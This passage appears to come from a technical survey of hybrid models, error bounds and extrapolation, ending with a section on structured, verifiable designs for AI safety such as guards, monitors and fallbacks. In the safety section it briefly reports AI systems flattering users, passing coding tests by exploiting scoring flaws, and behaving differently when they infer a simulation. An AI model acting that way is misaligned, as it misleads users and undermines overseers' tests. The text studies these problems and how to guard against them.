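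Samadi and Schuppert formalize a similar division. They prove that only the written part of a hybrid model determines which outcomes are admissible, while the learned part determines how the model distributes probability among them. The proof takes the input as given, so here it would apply to the estimated angle, not the real one.

### How errors build up along a chain

The path shows which fitted parts can affect an output but not by how much. Suppose a model has n stages in a row. Stage k is wrong by at most εₖ on any input it receives, and the correct version of that stage magnifies a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lₖ. The error eₖ after stage k then satisfies

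eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ · eₖ₋₁

The first term is the stage's own error, and the second is the magnified error from earlier stages. Starting from e₀ = 0, three stages give

e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁

Each later stage multiplies all the errors before it. If every stage has the same ε and L, the sum is

eₙ ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With twenty stages and an error of 0.0001 per stage, the bound is about 0.66 for a factor of 1.5 and 0.002 for a factor of 1.

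Rocha and colleagues, who derive the general bound, conclude that composition preserves exactness but not approximation. That needs some qualification, because an exact stage adds no error of its own but still magnifies the errors that reach it. If only the first of the twenty stages is fitted, its error of 0.0001 can grow to 0.22 by the end, but if only the last is fitted, the error stays at 0.0001. Composition does preserve approximation when the stages shrink differences. With a factor of 0.5, the bound stays below 0.0002 for any number of stages.

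The bound is a worst case, since errors can cancel. It assumes that εₖ holds on the inputs the stage actually receives. If earlier errors push those inputs outside the training data, the stage's error may be far larger than it was in testing.

A network's violation of its equation can grow abruptly. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) ran a network for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the flame-front model from the section on long simulations. At each step, they computed proven upper and lower limits on how badly the prediction violated the equation. The violation stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11, as the predicted field developed sharp features. The limits stayed within 15% of each other, so the jump came from the network rather than from loose limits.

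### The radial wave

The path rule is also relevant to whether a model can indicate where it is reliable. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function sin(x² + y²). Their networks with sine units had fitted this function closely but had not extrapolated well. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lay 2.2 to 4 from the origin.

A program that searched over formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points, with a residual of about 10⁻³². The best formula not equivalent to it had a residual about thirty orders of magnitude larger.

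The researchers then used the formula to work out which test points have values that the training data already determine. With u = x² + y², the training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points cover u from 4.84 to 16. The wave repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so its values from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 repeat values from the training range. These two intervals make up 6.27 of the 11.16 units tested, or 56.2%, and contained 56.3% of the actual test points.

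| Test points | Formula's error | Error of six networks | Networks' disagreement as a share of their error | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of training values (56.3%) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.43 | 23% | Rejects |
| The rest (43.7%) | Not given | 4.21 | 24% | Rejects |

A model that always output 0 would have an error of at most 1. The networks' errors were much larger, and estimating the error from the disagreement between networks gave only about a quarter of its actual size.

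The distance detector, which rejects inputs far from every training point, rejected both groups. The points that copied training values were farther from the data on average (1.16, compared with 0.82 for the other group). In a random pair with one point from each group, the copying point was farther 69% of the time.

The detector's rejections in the first group were correct as warnings about the networks, whose answers there were badly wrong. Rocha and colleagues call these rejections false, but they would be false only if taken as warnings about the formula.

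The 56.3% figure is also too low a measure of what the formula determines. Anyone who accepts sin(x² + y²) can calculate its value at every distance. Even without that calculation, one can use the symmetry of a sine wave about its peaks. For instance, the value at u = 6 equals the value at about u = 3.42, which is inside the training range. Together, repetition and symmetry link every test point to the training data. Both properties come from choosing a formula with a sine in it, not from the data alone, which span only 0.61 of a period.

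The search could choose that formula only because sine was among its allowed operators. Without sine, as the last section mentioned, it returned a wrong formula and gave no warning. A comparison with the runner-up would not have exposed the mistake. The researchers scored each candidate by

n · ln(mean squared error) + k · ln n

where n is the number of points, k is the number of adjustable parameters and lower is better. The wrong formula led by 64, well above their threshold of 27, although the leading candidates' residuals were within 4% of one another. With 1,200 points, a slight difference in fit produces a decisive lead. The clue was the size of the residual, 0.022, which was about four orders of magnitude above the noise.

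A program can check for this by giving no answer when even its best candidate fits badly. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes a system that chooses among hypotheses about a scene's geometry and abstains if the best one misses the observed image by more than 2 pixels, a threshold fixed in advance. The check works only if the wrong answer's error is noticeably larger than the noise. The odd-power formula for the pendulum's drag could easily pass, because it nearly matched the truth at every training speed.

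A definite hypothesis can come from fitting the numbers in a single formula as well as from searching over discrete formulas. Rocha and colleagues also fitted the three numbers in A sin(ωu + φ), and the best fit had just as clear a lead over its nearest rival. When a network blended the same functions freely, its best fit had no such lead.

### Whether only exact models generalize

Rocha and colleagues argue from results like these for a much stronger criterion. They propose that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must match those of the real process on every admissible input.

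They say that this criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that agrees exactly with a curved law on inputs chosen by an adversary. Such a result is unlikely, because approximations are rarely exact. The criterion is nearly true by definition if it is about perfect agreement at any distance from the data, but it is too strong as a claim about useful accuracy, because some approximations have proven error bounds outside their data. One example is the earlier bound on the pendulum's drag, which is based on known rates of change.

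Another result on their list is a model that keeps improving outside its data, as the data grow, on a function it cannot represent exactly. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove a result of this kind for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them near every point, even for complex inputs. The simplest case has one input. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 and the model must extrapolate to ω. A polynomial of degree n can then have an error that shrinks roughly like

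n · (ζ/ρ)ⁿ, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

where ρ measures how far the function stays smooth around the data. For 1/(3 − x), which is infinite at x = 3, ρ is about 5.83. Extrapolating to x = 2 gives ζ = 3.73, so each extra degree eventually cuts the error by about 36%. No polynomial equals 1/(3 − x), but the error at x = 2 can be as small as one likes.

Noise limits this because tiny measurement errors can ruin the prediction. For example, a tenth-degree polynomial that stays within one millionth of zero throughout the data can still reach 0.26 at x = 2. Demanet and Townsend find in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) that, when samples of such one-input functions are imperfect, adding more beyond a sufficient number does not reduce the extrapolation error.

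The main theorems of Adcock and colleagues apply to functions of many inputs whose influence declines quickly enough from one input to the next. For these functions, the error over a box larger than the training region keeps falling as samples are added, without the exponential sensitivity to noise. The theorems cover approximation by polynomials and by specially constructed tanh networks. In experiments, more conventional networks also improved outside their data. The researchers acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption and that their constructed networks do no better than the polynomials they approximate.

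A bound can even cover inputs of unlimited size. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, study networks that imitate algorithms on graphs, such as finding the shortest paths from one point to all others. They prove that a network trained on finitely many small graphs can stay within any chosen error on graphs of any size. Three conditions must hold:

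- The training loss is low enough.
- A penalty keeps the network's rate of change near or below a known limit for the algorithm.
- Every possible graph is close to some training example, under a suitable measure of distance.

The last condition means that a huge graph need not count as far from the data.

Other methods bound the error of each finished prediction without changing the network. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, trained networks to predict the electric potential and current around an electrode used to treat heart tissue. By construction, the predicted potential has the right voltages at the boundaries and the predicted current conserves charge. For any such pair, a classical theorem gives lower and upper limits on the true electrical impedance, and a separate program calculates them.

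Inside the training range, these limits were at most 0.0021% apart. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% apart and contained the true value in all 14 tests. Statistical intervals calibrated to contain the true value 90% of the time on familiar inputs did so in none of those tests. The limits hold whatever the fitted network predicts, so they pass the replacement test. For a different type of network, the limits were still valid but useless, because they were more than a hundred times the impedance apart.

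Hsiang and colleagues start from the residual, the amount by which a prediction violates its equation. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a, on an interval of length 1,

error ≤ (largest residual)/8 + error at the boundaries

Their network's residual was at most 0.11, which gave an error bound of 0.016, and the actual error was 0.003. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves and can greatly amplify small disturbances, the bound was 18 and the actual error was 0.0007. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) likewise concludes that bounding the error requires assumptions about the solution's regularity as well as a small residual.

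An approximation can also succeed by luck. The tanh and sigmoid networks did so on soil settlement because the true curve flattened, as their outputs do. Rocha and colleagues accept such cases as exceptions.

Finally, few written equations would meet the criterion. Drag proportional to v², for example, is an approximation that engineers trust over a certain range of speeds. Approximate equations like this are useful outside a model's training data because engineers have some idea of how large the errors can be there.

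### Where exact parts still fail

Even a correct equation gives wrong answers if its inputs are in the wrong form. The pendulum's gravity term expects radians. If the program passes it 37 degrees as the number 37, the sine comes out as −0.64 instead of 0.60, and the computed gravity pushes the weight the wrong way. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that exact calculation cannot correct a wrong encoding. A false constraint on the outputs, as with the leaking tanks, does similar damage.

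The program may also solve a different equation from the one the modeller wrote down. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct solver, and all five versions passed the usual test, which checks whether the answers converge as the grid becomes finer. One bug treated a grounded boundary as insulated, which left the answer only 0.2% off. Another solver, written by a language model, never solved the equation, but its answers also converged. Dovelos's checker caught the five bugs and found no support for the other solver's answer, because it compares each output with a separate specification of the problem.

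Solvers also stop before they reach the exact answer, usually when an estimate of the remaining error falls below a chosen tolerance. A step accurate to 0.0001 therefore counts as a stage with ε = 0.0001 in the accumulation bound, even if it contains no network. Twenty such steps with a factor of 1.5 again give a bound of 0.66. A solver may also reach its iteration limit first and return an answer outside the tolerance. Conventional solvers can report when this happens, but a network that returns the solution in one pass has no built-in check that its answer is within tolerance.

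Checks at grid points can miss what happens between them. Hsiang and colleagues give an example with eight grid points and the disturbance

0.1 · (1 − cos 16πx)

which is zero at all eight. A check that reads the input only at those points registers no change, but the disturbance raises the output of their example model by 0.1 everywhere.

A constraint layer can also receive an input for which no permitted output exists. Suppose a network reads the gauges on the two tanks and reports a total of 17 litres, but each tank holds at most 8, so no pair of volumes satisfies both conditions. CAffNet, which discards every candidate that violates a constraint, would have no candidates left. A layer that runs for a fixed number of rounds would still return an answer, perhaps 8.5 litres in each tank, which overfills both.

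Samadi and Schuppert's definition of a hybrid model avoids this case by assuming that the constraints have a solution and that a fixed solver picks one if there are several. In practice, the program has to test whether a solution exists. If none does, at least one reading or constraint must be wrong, because the real tanks satisfy every true constraint. The program should report the error instead of returning a compromise.

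## The case for structured models in AI safety

When no permitted output exists for the two tanks, a well-written program stops and reports an error. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems in general to do the same, including agents that write software or run machines. They argue that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs matters most for safety, that testing can't cover those inputs, and that explicit structure holds on every input. They conclude that designers should make more of each system explicit.

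### The premises and the replies to them

An AI agent changes its own surroundings, so it will often face situations missing from its training data, and attackers look for such situations. But many failures happen on ordinary inputs. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference, gives examples. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, and one system passed its programming tests by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In both cases, training rewarded the wrong behavior, so better extrapolation would only lead the system to pursue the wrong objective in new situations too.

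The premise about testing is harder to dispute. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from its usual inputs. If it failed 0.1% of the time, its chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate on usual inputs is below 0.1%, but has learned nothing about other inputs. Song and colleagues also note that some current systems behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation.

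Formal verification, the usual alternative to testing, means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that this moves the problem instead of solving it. A proof about the world needs a model of the world, and someone has to show that the model is accurate, including in unfamiliar situations. Physics offers good evidence of such accuracy, because conservation of energy has passed tests under a far wider range of conditions than any AI system will. No model of how people respond to a message has comparable evidence behind it.

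A rule built explicitly into a model holds on every input, even if the rule is false. A true rule may still not make the predictions accurate, as the climate emulator showed.

Making more of a system explicit also has a drawback. General-purpose models have advanced mostly without such structure, and even AlphaFold 3 has no built-in rotational symmetry. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and have to manage their risks. However, the part that produces the answers doesn't have to be explicit. A network can propose an action, and a small explicit program can allow or block it.

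### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a family of designs along these lines in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

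A single water tank is enough to show how the parts fit together. The tank holds 8 litres, and each minute a neural network requests up to 1 litre more from a pump. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The world model is one line:

next level = level + water pumped in

A guard program refuses any request that would take the next level above 8 litres. The tank starts at 8 litres or less, so in the model it never overflows, whatever the network requests. The verifier therefore doesn't have to examine the network's weights. This avoids another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools.

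If the tank is left out in the rain, it overflows even though the guard rejects every request at 8 litres. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the equation, which doesn't include rain. The guarantee depends on what the modeller wrote down. The same is true of a projection layer, which kept the two tanks' predicted total at 10 litres after one of them had leaked.

Where the outcome is uncertain, the verifier would prove a limit on the probability of harm. Errors in the world model then add up. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any next event is wrong by at most ε. Over n steps,

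real probability of harm ≤ probability in the model + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the added term is about 8% after a day and over 90% after a month. This is a worst case, but it shows how accurate a model must be to support a small limit over a long period. ε must also hold in unfamiliar states, where the model has to extrapolate.

High average accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safe to plan with, because planning makes the model's errors matter more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that an optimizer can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a safe and very profitable outcome for one plan in 10,000. A plan picked at random will almost never be one of these. But a planner that compares a million plans will evaluate about 100 of them, and will probably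 choose one because it selects the plan with the highest predicted profit.

Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator can come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. This is an advantage of explicit models, because an engineer can at least check whether the stated conditions still hold.

### ARIA's change of plan

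Dalrymple also launched a programme to develop this approach at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers, which are guards like the one on the tank.

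The plan has since changed. In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

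ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and focused on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, restated the programme's aims in May 2026. She writes in the new programme thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

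According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These changes support the critics on one point, because general-purpose models improved so quickly that ARIA no longer saw much value in building specialised ones. The changes don't show that the guarantees fail, since ARIA changed course before running the second round of physical applications. The new focus is also the area where a world model is easiest to get right, because a program's code already describes most of what it does.

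Formal verification has a good precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle to wider use was the effort of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the system. AI provers are now removing much of that obstacle, as the very large Lean proofs of 2026 show. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

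Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, for frontier models themselves, "it is not possible to use these techniques to make strong assurance" with current methods, though they recommended further work on the techniques. The contributors included Dalrymple, who is a proponent of the approach. Better provers have since made proofs easier to produce, but the necessary world models are still missing.

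### What proofs leave out

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to fail, but the guarantee did not cover a faulty transistor or the physics of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

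Biology is harder to model than a landing. Some researchers have proposed machines that make DNA only after proving it safe. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one deliberately minimal cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of the body's starting state.

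A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was much narrower and included machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That proof requires a model of the machine and a list of pathogens, but no model of the body. Dickson's argument also sets too high a standard in general. Engineers don't simulate every atom of a bridge, because limits on its load and strength are enough. However, this approach requires knowing the limits, and nobody knows them for a new virus.

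Social effects are even harder to express as equations. A genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so even a perfect test of authenticity would not detect all misinformation. Song and colleagues describe human preferences as changeable, dependent on context and sometimes self-contradictory. People also disagree about how AI should behave. Voting and similar procedures can settle such disagreements for practical purposes, but they don't produce an equation for what is good.

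There are also mathematical limits, which go back to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A checker that could always determine whether a program will delete a certain file would solve this problem. To find out whether a program that never touches the file stops, we could add a final line that deletes the file and run the checker on the result. The new program deletes the file exactly when the original would have stopped, so no such checker can exist.

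Recent papers prove related limits on AI safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions, in which a safe system never makes a false claim and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human ability.

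Theorems of the first kind imply that a checker that never approves a dangerous program must also reject some safe ones. Engineers can still write programs that it can approve. The guard on the tank, for example, has a two-step proof. But an AI system limited to provably safe actions will sometimes refuse harmless and useful ones. The theorems don't show how often this would happen in practice.

### Partial rules, cautious models and fallbacks

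The approach doesn't require a complete theory of human values, because a specification can cover one kind of harm, such as overflowing a tank or accepting a network connection without the right credentials. In one of Ammann's examples, the specification limits how much an AI system can raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

Partial specifications leave gaps. A list of banned pathogens doesn't cover new ones, and Song and colleagues warn that people can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. The risks allowed for individual decisions can also add up. If each of 1,000 decisions may raise the probability of a disaster by 0.001, together they could make the disaster certain, so the specification also needs to limit the total increase.

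A cautious world model can allow for things that the modeller can't predict. Suppose it never rains more than 0.5 litres a minute into the tank, and a drain can remove 1 litre a minute. The guard now permits a request only if

level + request + 0.5 ≤ 8

Otherwise it blocks the request and opens the drain. When a request is allowed, the level stays at or below 8 litres even in the heaviest rain. When one is blocked, the level falls by at least half a litre. The tank therefore never overflows, and no weather forecast is needed. The drawback is that the network can no longer pump the level above 7.5 litres.

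The model may still be wrong, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and Ammann's thesis both include a monitor to detect this and a safe backup controller. Suppose a storm brings 0.8 litres a minute. The tank contains 5 litres and the network adds 1. According to the model, the level can't exceed 6.5 litres, but the gauge reads 6.8. The monitor detects the mismatch and opens the drain, and the level then falls by 0.2 litres a minute.

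If the tank had started at 7 litres and the network had requested 0.5, the guard would have allowed it. The level would have reached 8.3, and the tank would have overflowed before the monitor could react. In a storm of 1.2 litres a minute, the drain would be too small even with an early warning. A monitor therefore needs enough time to act, and the fallback must work in the conditions that made the model fail.

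General AI systems often lack such a fallback. Song and colleagues note that shutting a system down may require handing a critical task, such as driving, to another system. Switching off an agent also doesn't retrieve a message it has already sent. Some harms can't be measured directly. A monitor can compare a water level with a prediction, but it's much less clear what it should measure to detect that an AI adviser is gradually misleading people.

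The specification can also be cautious. Song and colleagues describe a proposed "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate whether an action might violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block it if so. This would help when the rules are ambiguous, but the estimates would come from a learned model and could be wrong for unfamiliar actions. Some versions might provide error bounds, but only under additional assumptions.

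### World models that people could read

The world model discussed so far is one line long. In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, Ruthenis (2025) hopes to produce a vast one that contains enough knowledge to help solve problems such as AI alignment but is not part of an agent. Reading it would be much like reading a large codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

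People understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, such as a body into organs or an economy into companies, and explaining the whole in terms of those parts. Ruthenis infers from this that the world itself has a structure that allows it. The shortest complete description of a large and varied set of data should then use that structure, because doing so lets the description state each shared fact only once.

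To keep the description readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. The description might need unfamiliar concepts, but these would have to be defined in Python, and the shortest definitions should build on one another in simple steps. A huge neural network would be a longer description of the same knowledge, because every weight would add to the length.

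One objection is that any good model of the world must be messy. Ruthenis answers that people can already reason about their own world models in symbols. A second objection is that symbolic learning has a poor record. Ruthenis attributes this to the difficulty of finding a good model by moving from one symbolic structure to the next. Only the finished model has to be symbolic, so a different kind of process could find it. The predator-prey researchers tried something similar on a small scale, training networks first and then extracting formulas, with mixed success.

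A short description isn't necessarily readable. When programmers compete to write the shortest possible code, the results can be baffling. Ruthenis expects some of this unreadability and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so a real system would have to use a longer one, which might lack the hoped-for structure.

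The agenda is at an early stage. In September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory for learning abstractions well developed. But the problem of recognising a familiar abstraction in a new setting had not yet been formally stated, and work on sorting raw data into suitable examples had barely begun. Ruthenis guessed that the project would take three to five years, or at most a decade.

Keeping the model separate from an agent may not keep it safe. Hatfield-Dodds argues that someone will ask any sufficiently capable tool for the best action, expressed as robot commands, and run those commands in a loop. Ruthenis also recognises that a powerful model, or the process that creates it, could itself be dangerous.

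Whether explicit structure is easier to understand than a network depends partly on what people need to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between an interpretable world model and an interpretable policy, which is how the AI system chooses its actions. In chess, the world model is the rules of the game, which fit on a few pages. The policy can be a strong chess network, and nobody can write down everything such a network has learned. Someone who wants to prove that the network never makes an illegal move only has to read the rules.

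The real world has no such rulebook, and a model of it could be too long for anyone to check. Perhaps nobody has fully checked even the definitions behind the Lean proof about finite simple groups. But a reader can at least look up one definition and work out what follows from it, as an engineer could with the mistaken v³ term in the pendulum's drag. Networks are harder to inspect this way, and Song and colleagues say current tools for explaining their behaviour are often unreliable. The advantage of explicit structure is therefore clearest for small parts of a model. Nobody has yet built a readable world model large enough to test whether this advantage extends to the whole.

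### What carries over from physics and engineering

Guarantees that hold for any network output carry over best to AI safety. They pass the replacement test from the last section, so they apply whether the network controls a pump or writes software. A guard can check an agent's request to open a file or transfer money just as it checks a request for water. The proof then depends on the guard, the software that enforces its decisions and the hardware they run on.

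Cautious models can also be used for systems with quantities that engineers can measure and limit, such as power grids and supply chains, where electricity and stock have to balance. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Such models can support useful guarantees if the team's limits on demand and delays are right.

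Song and colleagues suggest a way to tell which skills people can turn into verified code. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how they recognise a parent's face. A designer could therefore move the steering into explicit code and leave the recognition to a network, though the network's mistakes would still affect everything that depends on it.

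Several of the mathematical results in earlier sections don't carry over to language or social situations. Nearest-point projection never increases the error when the permitted set is convex and contains the truth, but convexity is defined using straight lines between points, and there is no straight line between two emails. The error bounds assumed a limit on how fast the answer changes with the input, but deleting the word "not" from an instruction can reverse its meaning. Using relative humidity as an input made a warmer atmosphere resemble the one in the training data, but nobody knows of a formula that would do the same for a society that AI has changed.

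A guard can prevent an agent from emailing anyone outside an approved list, but nobody has an equation for whether an email to someone on the list will mislead them.
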